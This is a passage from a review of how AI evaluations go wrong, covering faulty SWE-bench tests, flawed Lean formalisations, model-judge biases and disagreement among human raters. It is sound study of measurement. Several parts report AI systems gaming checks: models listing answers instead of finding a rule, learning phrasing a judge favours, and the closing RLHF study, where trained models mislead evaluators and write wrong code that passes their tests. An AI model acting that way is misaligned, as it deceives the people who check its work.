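Some wrong verdicts come from the grading setup rather than the content of the tests. A test may fail because the grading machine has a different version of Python, or the grading program may misread the log of the test run. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that repaired the log-reading code for two subsets of SWE-bench. The repair alone changed the verdicts on 64 patches in one subset and 79 in the other.

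More often, the tests themselves are too strict or too lenient. OpenAI gives an example of an overly strict test from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. A user had asked for pylint's class diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the user had not mentioned, and their test file imports that function by name. If a patch draws the diagrams correctly but gives its function a different name, the test file crashes on import, before checking any diagrams.

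In another case, the tests cover more than the task. The developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems with one function in a single update. The benchmark describes only one of the three, but the tests check all of them. Models often fixed the described problem and failed on the other two.

Lenient tests accept incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the relevant code from tests that run it but don't check its behaviour closely enough. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weak test of missing values in the charting library seaborn that accepted an incorrect patch. It also cites an earlier finding that agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without solving them. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened.

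Wu and colleagues report a larger check, in which researchers ran all of the developers' available tests, instead of only the benchmark's selection, on 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker, allowed several attempts, found a known-wrong patch that passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure measures how many test suites a deliberate attack can get past. It is weak evidence of how often a model that isn't trying to get past them will produce a wrong patch that passes.

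### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 of these that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

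The audit found material faults in the tests or the description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy case, and 5.1% had other faults. At least 16% of the full benchmark was therefore faulty even after the original screening.

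Some models could pass the unfair tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from Django's release history in its written reasoning. Strict tests therefore put models that solve a problem independently at a disadvantage to models that remember the developers' solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

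It withdrew that recommendation about five months later. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and the best models' pass rate on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then had two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed a first opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

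The review with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that checked too little of the requested feature. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

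Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) criticises OpenAI for not publishing either audit's verdicts on individual tasks. Without them, outsiders can't recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks.

### What the choice of tasks hides

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks in the first audit because o3 had often failed them. Choosing tasks this way works well for finding tests that reject correct patches, since such tests cause failures, but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong ones. If a test suite accepted almost anything, o3 would have passed it nearly every time, and the task would not have entered the audit. The low share of lenient tests among the faults is therefore no evidence that they are rare in SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues add that the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the sample was not representative.

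The second audit started from all 731 tasks and did find lenient tests. But only the 286 flagged tasks received a close review, so nobody knows how many faults the filter missed among the other 445. The 30% estimate could therefore be too low.

*swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead covers 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which its author audited with help from Claude shortly after OpenAI had recommended the benchmark. It reports that the most common fault in the tests was leniency. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. One person's audit with an AI assistant is weaker evidence than a review by five engineers per task, but its random sample could include tasks that every model passes.

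One of the post's examples produces both kinds of error. A project called flipt had an operator, "is not one of", that mistakenly did the same as "is one of". The benchmark copied the project's tests from before the developers noticed the mistake. Those tests require the answer "false" when the operator checks whether 3 is absent from a list that doesn't contain it, so a correct patch fails and a patch that repeats the mistake passes.

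### Why adding tests is only a partial remedy

Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding tests can only reduce the number that pass. This can raise specificity and lower sensitivity, but it cannot do the reverse. Whether the added tests are worthwhile depends on how many of the newly rejected patches are wrong.

The SWE-ABS project used AI to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The team inspected all 500 tasks, found that the new tests for 53 of them depended on details of the developers' own patch, and revised or removed those tests. In the evaluation that followed, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. Without the inspection, they would also have rejected some correct patches, as in the pylint case.

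Even people can find it hard to decide whether a rejected patch is wrong. In the study of 877 patches, researchers also generated inputs on which the model's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently, and they found such inputs for 260 patches. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often because the original report doesn't specify what the program should do. More tests can't make up for a task that only loosely defines what is being measured, which laboratory medicine calls the measurand.

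A stricter test suite still measures only what its tests cover. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) found that 221 of 644 patches that passed functional tests broke requirements taken from real code reviews. If the target is whether the bug is fixed, many of those passes may be correct, but maintainers could still refuse to merge the patches.

### What a checked proof establishes

Verifying a formal proof comes closest to a check that can't be wrong. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can verify it, and its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows. But somebody first has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel doesn't check that translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) shows that these translations are often wrong.

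Some mistakes make a problem easier. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the second part. An early version of another problem had assumptions that contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" it without doing the mathematics. Other mistakes make a problem impossible. In one benchmark, the original text had swapped two variables in the solution of an equation, which made the statement false, so a system should not be faulted for failing to prove it.

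A less obvious risk is that a formula can look right to a mathematician but mean something else under Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives zero.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the computer could prove a fault, for example by finding a counterexample to the statement. Many of the variants contain the same problems and some warnings are false alarms, so these figures are not error rates. The researchers corrected subsets of the problems and found that the faults had raised some scores and lowered others.

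The software around the kernel can also fail. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let one command report success without the kernel properly checking the result. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Updating Lean fixes this, but no version can check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Someone who understands both the problem and Lean has to read the statement to check that, but they don't have to read the proof, which may be far longer.

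### What determines the direction of the error

Rule-based checks can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Answer checkers for maths mostly make the first kind of error, because they look for a match with one known answer. A right answer can take many forms, while a wrong one rarely matches by accident. An evaluator can therefore trust nearly every pass and recheck only the rejections, perhaps with a model judge. Passes from a test suite are harder to trust, because the suite only samples a program's behaviour, and a wrong program can pass if its faults lie outside the sample.

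Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a check wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers depends on what it tests and who built it. They describe a logic benchmark in which a model should find a general rule that sorts examples into groups. The program checks only whether the examples are grouped correctly, so a model can pass by listing the answer for each one. Models trained against such a check learned to do this. The program is as rigid as any answer checker, but it wrongly accepts these lists because it tests a consequence of the rule instead of the rule itself.

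Who wrote a check matters because people write tests for different purposes. Developers usually write a test to confirm their own fix and have no reason to allow for solutions with other function names. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for tests that depend on names, paths or exact wording that the task never states. Such tests affected a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks whose descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost none in benchmarks whose creators had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

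In one of the benchmarks Ding studied, groups of tests with an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of the systems largely unchanged but changed their scores on particular projects. A developer who only wants to know which system is best may therefore be able to use such tests, but they are unsuitable for measuring how often a system succeeds.

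Tests written by AI models can be stricter still. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the developers' own patch. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which AI-written tests filtered patches. Although the filter was a program applying fixed rules, it often made both kinds of error. It passed only 20% of the patches that satisfied the benchmark, and fewer than half of the patches it passed satisfied the benchmark.

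## When do model judges give the wrong verdict?

Model judges avoid many of the false rejections that answer checkers make, but most accept too many answers that should fail. Many also respond to irrelevant factors, such as the order in which they read two answers.

### How an evaluator sets up a judge

The evaluator can ask the judge to give each output its own verdict or score, choose the better of two outputs, or rank a longer list. A score can show whether an output is good enough, but it depends on how generous the judge is. Generosity matters much less when the judge chooses between two outputs, because it benefits both. However, the choice doesn't show whether either output is good, and it can depend on the order in which the judge sees them.

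A judge's scores and rankings can give opposite impressions of whether it favours its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing which model had written which. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, on a scale of 0 to 5, than the other judges gave them, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. It seems to mark all answers harshly, but its own less so.

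The evaluator also decides whether to give the judge a rubric, a reference answer or both. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each contributes when GPT-5.2 judges writing. The researchers took 200 writing instructions with nine model-written texts for each, and 36 people with a background in writing rated the texts from 1 to 5. The researchers paired the texts and counted how often the judge and the people preferred the same one. In the full set-up, the judge had a rubric and a reference text, usually by a professional writer.

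| Task | Full set-up | Without the rubric | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a text | 88% | 76% | 72% |
| Expand an outline | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Revise a draft | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Write from a short instruction | 92% | 72% | 56% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so on the last task the judge was barely better than chance without a reference. Each task had only 50 instructions, which makes differences of a few points unreliable, but a drop from 92% to 56% is too large to dismiss. The reference probably helps by showing the judge what a good text for that instruction looks like. It can't work as an answer key, since two good essays on the same subject may have little in common. Somebody has to write or find the reference, though, and a judge that relies on it may repeat its mistakes.

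The rubric made much less difference in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria for a sample of 100 questions, the judges ranked the two answers the same way as before in 91.5% of comparisons. Those criteria were general, such as accuracy and completeness, and a judge would probably consider them anyway, whereas Feng and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each of their four tasks.

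### Accepting too much

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that model judges lean towards accepting answers. In one study they cite, a judge marking answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones (Youden's J = 0.50). A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones (J = 0.90). An evaluator who switched from the checker to the judge to recover correct answers in unusual formats would have rejected more correct answers overall and accepted wrong ones too.

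Judges also tend to be too lenient when they use rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge, measured against the verdicts of a panel of leading models, made 10.3% false acceptances and 6.8% false rejections on medical rubrics. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Some judges even approve responses with no content.

Model judges can credit an answer with claims it doesn't contain. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu built each answer to include only some of them, so the correct verdicts were known. Zhu often replaced a missing claim with a similar sentence that said something different. The judge then decided which claims each answer contained. Across the 180 answers for which it returned usable verdicts, it accepted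 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

In one case, a judge gave an answer about how a refrigerator removes heat credit for mentioning an expansion valve, though the answer said only that expansion cools the refrigerant. A person who knows how refrigerators work might fill in the same gap without noticing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might make such a judge noticeably stricter.

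Some model judges are too strict. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a verifier trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers had produced the wrong solutions artificially, which may have made them easier to recognise. Such a model returns a score, and the evaluator chooses the pass mark. A high pass mark could produce these error rates even if the model ranks solutions well.

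### Length and polish

According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), an early study by Zheng and others (2023) reported that model judges are biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. The study also found that the judges agreed well with people overall.

In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight on average. Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was as large as three places. Some of this may be justified, because a longer answer can cover more and completeness was one of the criteria. But they also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which some judges still gave long answers high scores after the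 researchers had matched them with unrelated questions, which completeness can't explain.

In a much larger study, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that answer length had almost no effect on judges' choices. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions with human verdicts, they correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. They warn against generalising from this result because they used only one set of instructions for choosing between two answers.

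The two studies differ in subject, in how many answers the judge saw at once and in how they measured the effect, so either result could be right for its own setting. Neither study lengthened answers without changing their content, a test that would separate the effect of length from the effect of content. An evaluator can easily run that test by padding some answers and checking whether their scores rise.

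Wording can affect a judge's verdict, as length can. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers trained a model against a judge that scores each step of its reasoning. The model's scores rose, but 43% of the gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses. Much of the gain therefore came from learning phrasing that this judge scored highly.

### The order of the answers

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality, so if a judge picks a different answer after the swap, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, unless the answers are equally good. This makes order effects easy to measure without human labels.

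Norman and colleagues showed model judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap was negligible for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004), but it was 0.083 for GPT-5.4. It was largest for the small model Qwen 3 8B, at 0.192, which means Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time.

The order of the answers seems to matter most when the judge can't tell which one is better. When the order was swapped, the median judge changed its choice on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, but on 17% from JudgeBench, whose 350 harder items have objectively correct answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) examined four judges on JudgeBench. Their original verdicts were right 60–69% of the time when the choice stayed the same after the swap, but only 47–51% of the time, about chance, when it changed. A changed verdict is a useful warning,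 but an unchanged verdict from these judges was still wrong in about a third of cases.

The same judge can favour different positions on different tasks. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, and found that it preferred the second. Among the 329 pairs on which order affected its verdict, it chose the second summary in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary even more strongly, by 794 to 1 among 908 such pairs, although Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 0.041 for it on MT-Bench. An evaluator can't simply look up a judge's order bias, because it also depends on the task and the instructions.

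The order in which a judge sees two answers can change many individual verdicts without changing which system wins overall. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared the same pair of models ten times in each order, and the same model won every time. A consistent winner is less likely when the two systems are nearly equal.

### The judge's own answers

A judge that favours its own answers may simply write better ones. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the panel as a whole also put it first by a wide margin. Ansari and colleagues therefore kept the answer fixed and compared its rank from its own model with its average rank from the other seven:

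Self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher, on average, than the other models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average difference was 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Even models with weak answers did this. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competing answers, but still placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

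Judges apparently favor their own answers even when they aren't told who wrote them. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the average effect slightly, by 0.09 places. Ansari and colleagues think the judges respond to style, formatting or habits of reasoning. They also cite earlier work by Wataoka and others in which judges rated text that a language model can easily predict higher than people did. A model can usually predict its own writing easily.

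Other measurements of self-preference have given less consistent results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared how ten judges scored their own work and others' work. Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. These raw gaps include real differences in quality, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality.

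*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also points out that a judge that can't solve a hard question will often choose a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. When a judge chooses its own wrong answer, this is evidence of self-preference only if it would choose an equally poor answer from another model less often.

Comparing ranks for the same answer, as the medical study does, controls for quality but doesn't show which judge is right. Suppose a model believes that one drug is the best treatment. It will recommend that drug in its answer and, as a judge, mark down answers that recommend another. The model is applying the same belief twice, though the result looks like self-preference. If the belief is wrong, both the answer and the verdict are wrong. If it is right, the other seven judges are too harsh on the answer. The doctors' review of the answers was still incomplete, so the 1.22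 places measure disagreement between models, not error. Until the review is complete, anyone who uses a competing model as the judge can't tell how much of that model's lead is deserved.

### Problems the judge can't solve

A model judge with no reference answer to compare a response against has to work out whether the response is right, and it may reject a correct one if its own solution is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges without references wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A judge that is lenient on average can therefore be far too strict on difficult problems.

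Strong models' mistakes are also harder to catch. In the same study, the judge's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering model became stronger. At 0.17, the judge accepted 83% of wrong answers. A stronger model probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors look more like correct work.

A judge that agrees with people on everyday questions may still fail on hard ones. Norman and colleagues found that all 21 judges agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench about equally well, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where the label depends on correctness, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench with a kappa of 0.47, but had only 0.28 on JudgeBench.

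The best judges in that study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched about 96% of the JudgeBench labels, even with Gemini's built-in reasoning turned off. Both date from February 2026, and later models can solve harder problems. But the tasks that distinguish the newest systems from one another are also harder, and a judge about as capable as those systems may fail on the same tasks.

### Repeatable verdicts and correct ones

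A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would not depend on the quality of the answers. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B came closest to this, with the highest agreement with itself across repeated runs (0.992) and the largest order bias.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured how repeatable model judges' ratings were and how well they agreed with people's ratings of the same responses. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote 300 short responses to 100 questions. Nine people rated each response from 0 to 100, and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each rated every response three times.

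| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the people's average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with the people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

The more repeatable judge agreed less with human raters and was more lenient. On the mathematics questions, LLaMA-3-8B's scores were almost uncorrelated with the human scores (0.026). The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap. The two model judges also agreed more with each other (0.531) than either did with the human raters, which suggests that they share some errors.

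Developers in 2026 have much better judges than these, and the answers they evaluate are much better than GPT-2's. Tiwari's correlations therefore reveal little about how accurate a current judge is. They do show that running a judge again is no substitute for comparing it with something better.

Newer judges can also give different verdicts on the same item from run to run, even with their randomness set to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, one judge's verdicts varied on about 21% of items and the other's on about 7.5%.

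Some evaluators instead borrow a statistic from educational testing that needs only one run and no correct labels. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, measures whether the items on a test tend to rank people in the same way. For a judge with a checklist of *K* items, it is

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*s*²)

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of answers that the judge marks as satisfying item *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The coefficient is high when some answers satisfy most items and others satisfy few. The formula does not use the correct verdicts.

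Zhu calculated KR-20, a reliability coefficient, from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the science answers and got 0.5223. The correct verdicts gave 0.5231, so a perfect judge would have scored about the same, and the low coefficient doesn't show that Haiku is a poor judge. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% left KR-20 almost unchanged when the answers also became more varied.

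KR-20 is still useful for checking whether a checklist ranks answers consistently, but measuring the judge's errors requires correct labels. Rewording the judge's instructions can show how much its verdicts depend on phrasing, but this also tests stability rather than correctness.

### Different cases are hard for judges and people

A model judge can agree with people about which outputs are good and still have trouble with different cases than they do. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using 1,600 machine-written news summaries from SummEval. Eight people and 17 open models had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

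The researchers used a Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing, to separate the quality of a summary from the strictness of its raters. In their version, the chance of a rating one step higher, *c* + 1 instead of *c*, depends on four things:

log [*P*(*c* + 1)/*P*(*c*)] = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − strictness on that criterion − difficulty of that step

The fitted model predicts each rating. A case counts as hard for a group of raters if their actual ratings are far from the predictions. Cong and colleagues fitted separate models for the people and the judges, then compared them.

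The two groups agreed moderately on quality, with a correlation of 0.372, but much less on which cases were hard, with a correlation of 0.145. Restricting the comparison to the three expert raters and the seven largest judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.688, but for hardness it was only 0.092.

The criterion made a large difference to how often cases were hard for the judges. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if it was above the median for its group. For consistency, 74.7% of the ratings were hard for the judges and 50.8% were hard for people. For coherence, 34.8% were hard for the judges and 57.3% for people. Checking consistency means comparing a summary's claims with the article, which may be difficult for small models. Coherence depends more on general impressions, and people may judge it by different standards.

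A case is "hard" in this sense if its ratings are erratic, whether or not they are wrong. If all 17 judges overrated a summary by the same amount on all four criteria, the Rasch model would treat the summary as high quality, and the case would look easy. The judges were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and rated only one kind of text. Still, an evaluator who asks people to review only the outputs with erratic ratings will probably miss many that people would find difficult, as well as any that the judges consistently get wrong.

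## When are human raters a poor reference?

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which they often call the "ground truth". That term is accurate only if each output has one correct verdict, the raters could recognise it, and the evaluator asked them about the right property.

Raters make mistakes, such as missing a bug. Two raters can also disagree without either being wrong. One doctor may want an answer to mention a rare side effect, while another thinks that would frighten the patient needlessly. Even careful raters who agree with each other are a poor reference if the evaluator asked which answer they liked but needs to know which one is true.

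### How far people agree

People agree well when they have the right answer in front of them. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three annotators compared each of 1,994 model answers with a reference answer and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. The annotators had relevant expertise and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks to continue. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801.

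Physicians often disagree about medical answers. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians judge whether a response meets a written criterion, for instance on emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were passes, two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.

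HealthBench scores its automated grader by macro F1. If *C* is the number of correct passes and *E* is the total number of errors, the F1 score for passes is 2*C*/(2*C* + *E*). The score for fails replaces *C* with the number of correct fails, and macro F1 is the average of the two scores. The hypothetical grader from the first section, with 51 correct passes, 36 correct fails and 13 errors, has a macro F1 of 0.87. *MeditronFO* (2026) applies this measure to a newer grader, Gemma 4 31B, and to the physicians, scoring each physician against the others who marked the same case.

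For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each comparison a score *H* of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then calculated

Agreement = average of (1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|)

A grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the experts' 70.8% is less impressive than it sounds.

| Task | Measure | People with each other | Automated grader with people |
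|---|---|---|---|
| Compare an answer with a reference (Judge's Verdict) | Kappa | 0.801 | 0.813 (best of 54 judges) |
| Apply a medical criterion (HealthBench) | Macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 (Gemma 4 31B), 0.709 (GPT-4.1) |
| Compare professional work (GDPval) | Agreement, with half credit for near misses | 70.8% | 65.7% |

GDPval's experts agreed with each other less about the work of more capable models, which was harder to tell apart from a professional's. The automated grader, based on GPT-5, also matched the experts less well on work by OpenAI's own strong models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own answers.

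### Agreement with people and correctness

Han and colleagues used the annotators' agreement to decide which judges count as human-like. They added each judge to the group of three annotators and calculated

*z* = (judge's average kappa − annotators' average kappa) / standard deviation of the annotators' kappas

A judge whose scores also correlated strongly with the annotators' counted as "human-like" if *z* was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

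Neither label shows that a judge's verdicts are right. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and all the annotators accept those 60 and the same 10 wrong answers, which sound convincing. A judge that makes the same 10 mistakes agrees with the annotators on all 100 answers, while a judge that makes no mistakes agrees with them on only 90, for a kappa of 0.78, and looks worse.

If the annotators' mistakes are independent, a more accurate judge can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. When each annotator answers about 90% of pass-or-fail questions correctly, two annotators agree 82% of the time, but a perfect judge agrees with each of them 90% of the time. Super-consistency could therefore be a sign of accuracy. Han and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that these judges oversimplify and miss the subtleties that people disagree about. They say their benchmark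 can't determine which explanation is correct.

This makes some of their results hard to interpret. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, was super-consistent with a kappa of 0.811, while OpenAI's much newer GPT-5 chat model reached only 0.720 and failed the test. GPT-5's lower kappa could mean that it is worse at this task, or that it holds partly correct answers to a stricter standard than the annotators did.

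The same caution applies to Gemma's small lead over the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas discuss a similar result, in which a jury of models agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other. They think the jury was probably more consistent than the clinicians, not a better judge of medicine.

### Mistakes or different standards?

Evaluators could remove little of the disagreement among physicians by adjusting for how strict each one is. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion explained 15.8% and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

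That remainder combines any stable differences of opinion between physicians with any variation in how the same physician would judge a response on different days. The data can't separate the two because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians marking AI answers are anywhere near as inconsistent, much of their disagreement is noise.

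Missing information accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. A separate group of physicians labelled many of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the medical evidence was unsettled, they disagreed on only 13.4%, perhaps because they could agree that it was unsettled.

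### Qualities that people score differently

How well people agree can also depend on which quality they are scoring. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) studied 242 customer-service conversations with AI voice agents for telecoms and retail companies. Three trained annotators and two model judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored the conversations using the same definitions. The researchers divided the range of the three annotators' average scores by their mean, then averaged the result over six combinations of industry and agent set-up.

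| Quality | Relative spread between annotators |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal after a speech-recognition error | 0.77 |
| Number of turns needed to recover from an error | 0.46 |
| Precision of the agent's requests for confirmation | 0.27 |
| Safety recall | 0.20 |
| Safety with irreversible actions | 0.15 |
| Turn efficiency | 0.14 |
| Accuracy on critical fields | 0.11 |

Correcting a model judge's scores to match one annotator can leave them far from another's. In one telecoms set-up, three annotators counted an average of 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns to recover from an error. GPT-4.1's count was much lower, and an evaluator would have to multiply it by 6.1, 9.3 or 22.4 to match each annotator respectively. For accuracy on critical fields in the same set-up, the three multipliers are much closer, all between 1.48 and 1.72.

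A large gap between people and judges is easier to correct if the people agree, because the correction then has a stable target. All three annotators gave the telecoms agents between 0.79 and 1.00 for safety with irreversible actions, and the scores of the annotator used as the baseline were four to six times as high as the judges'. Singh and colleagues attribute part of the gap to cases in which the agent passed a risky request to a human employee, which the judges sometimes credited as safe and sometimes penalised as an unfinished task. Clearer instructions to the judges might remove the need for a correction.

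These spreads probably make the annotators look more consistent than they were, because they compare averages over whole sets of conversations, and two annotators can have the same average while disagreeing about most individual conversations. One annotator's retail scores were identical for all three set-ups, so they provide no independent check on differences between set-ups.

### Persuasive wrong answers

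People can also agree on an answer because it persuaded all of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people accept wrong answers before and after a model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. Some evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. Others had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

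| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, evaluators on the reading task accepted more than half of its wrong answers, which is worse than chance. On the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, to imitate how people check code. After training, its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

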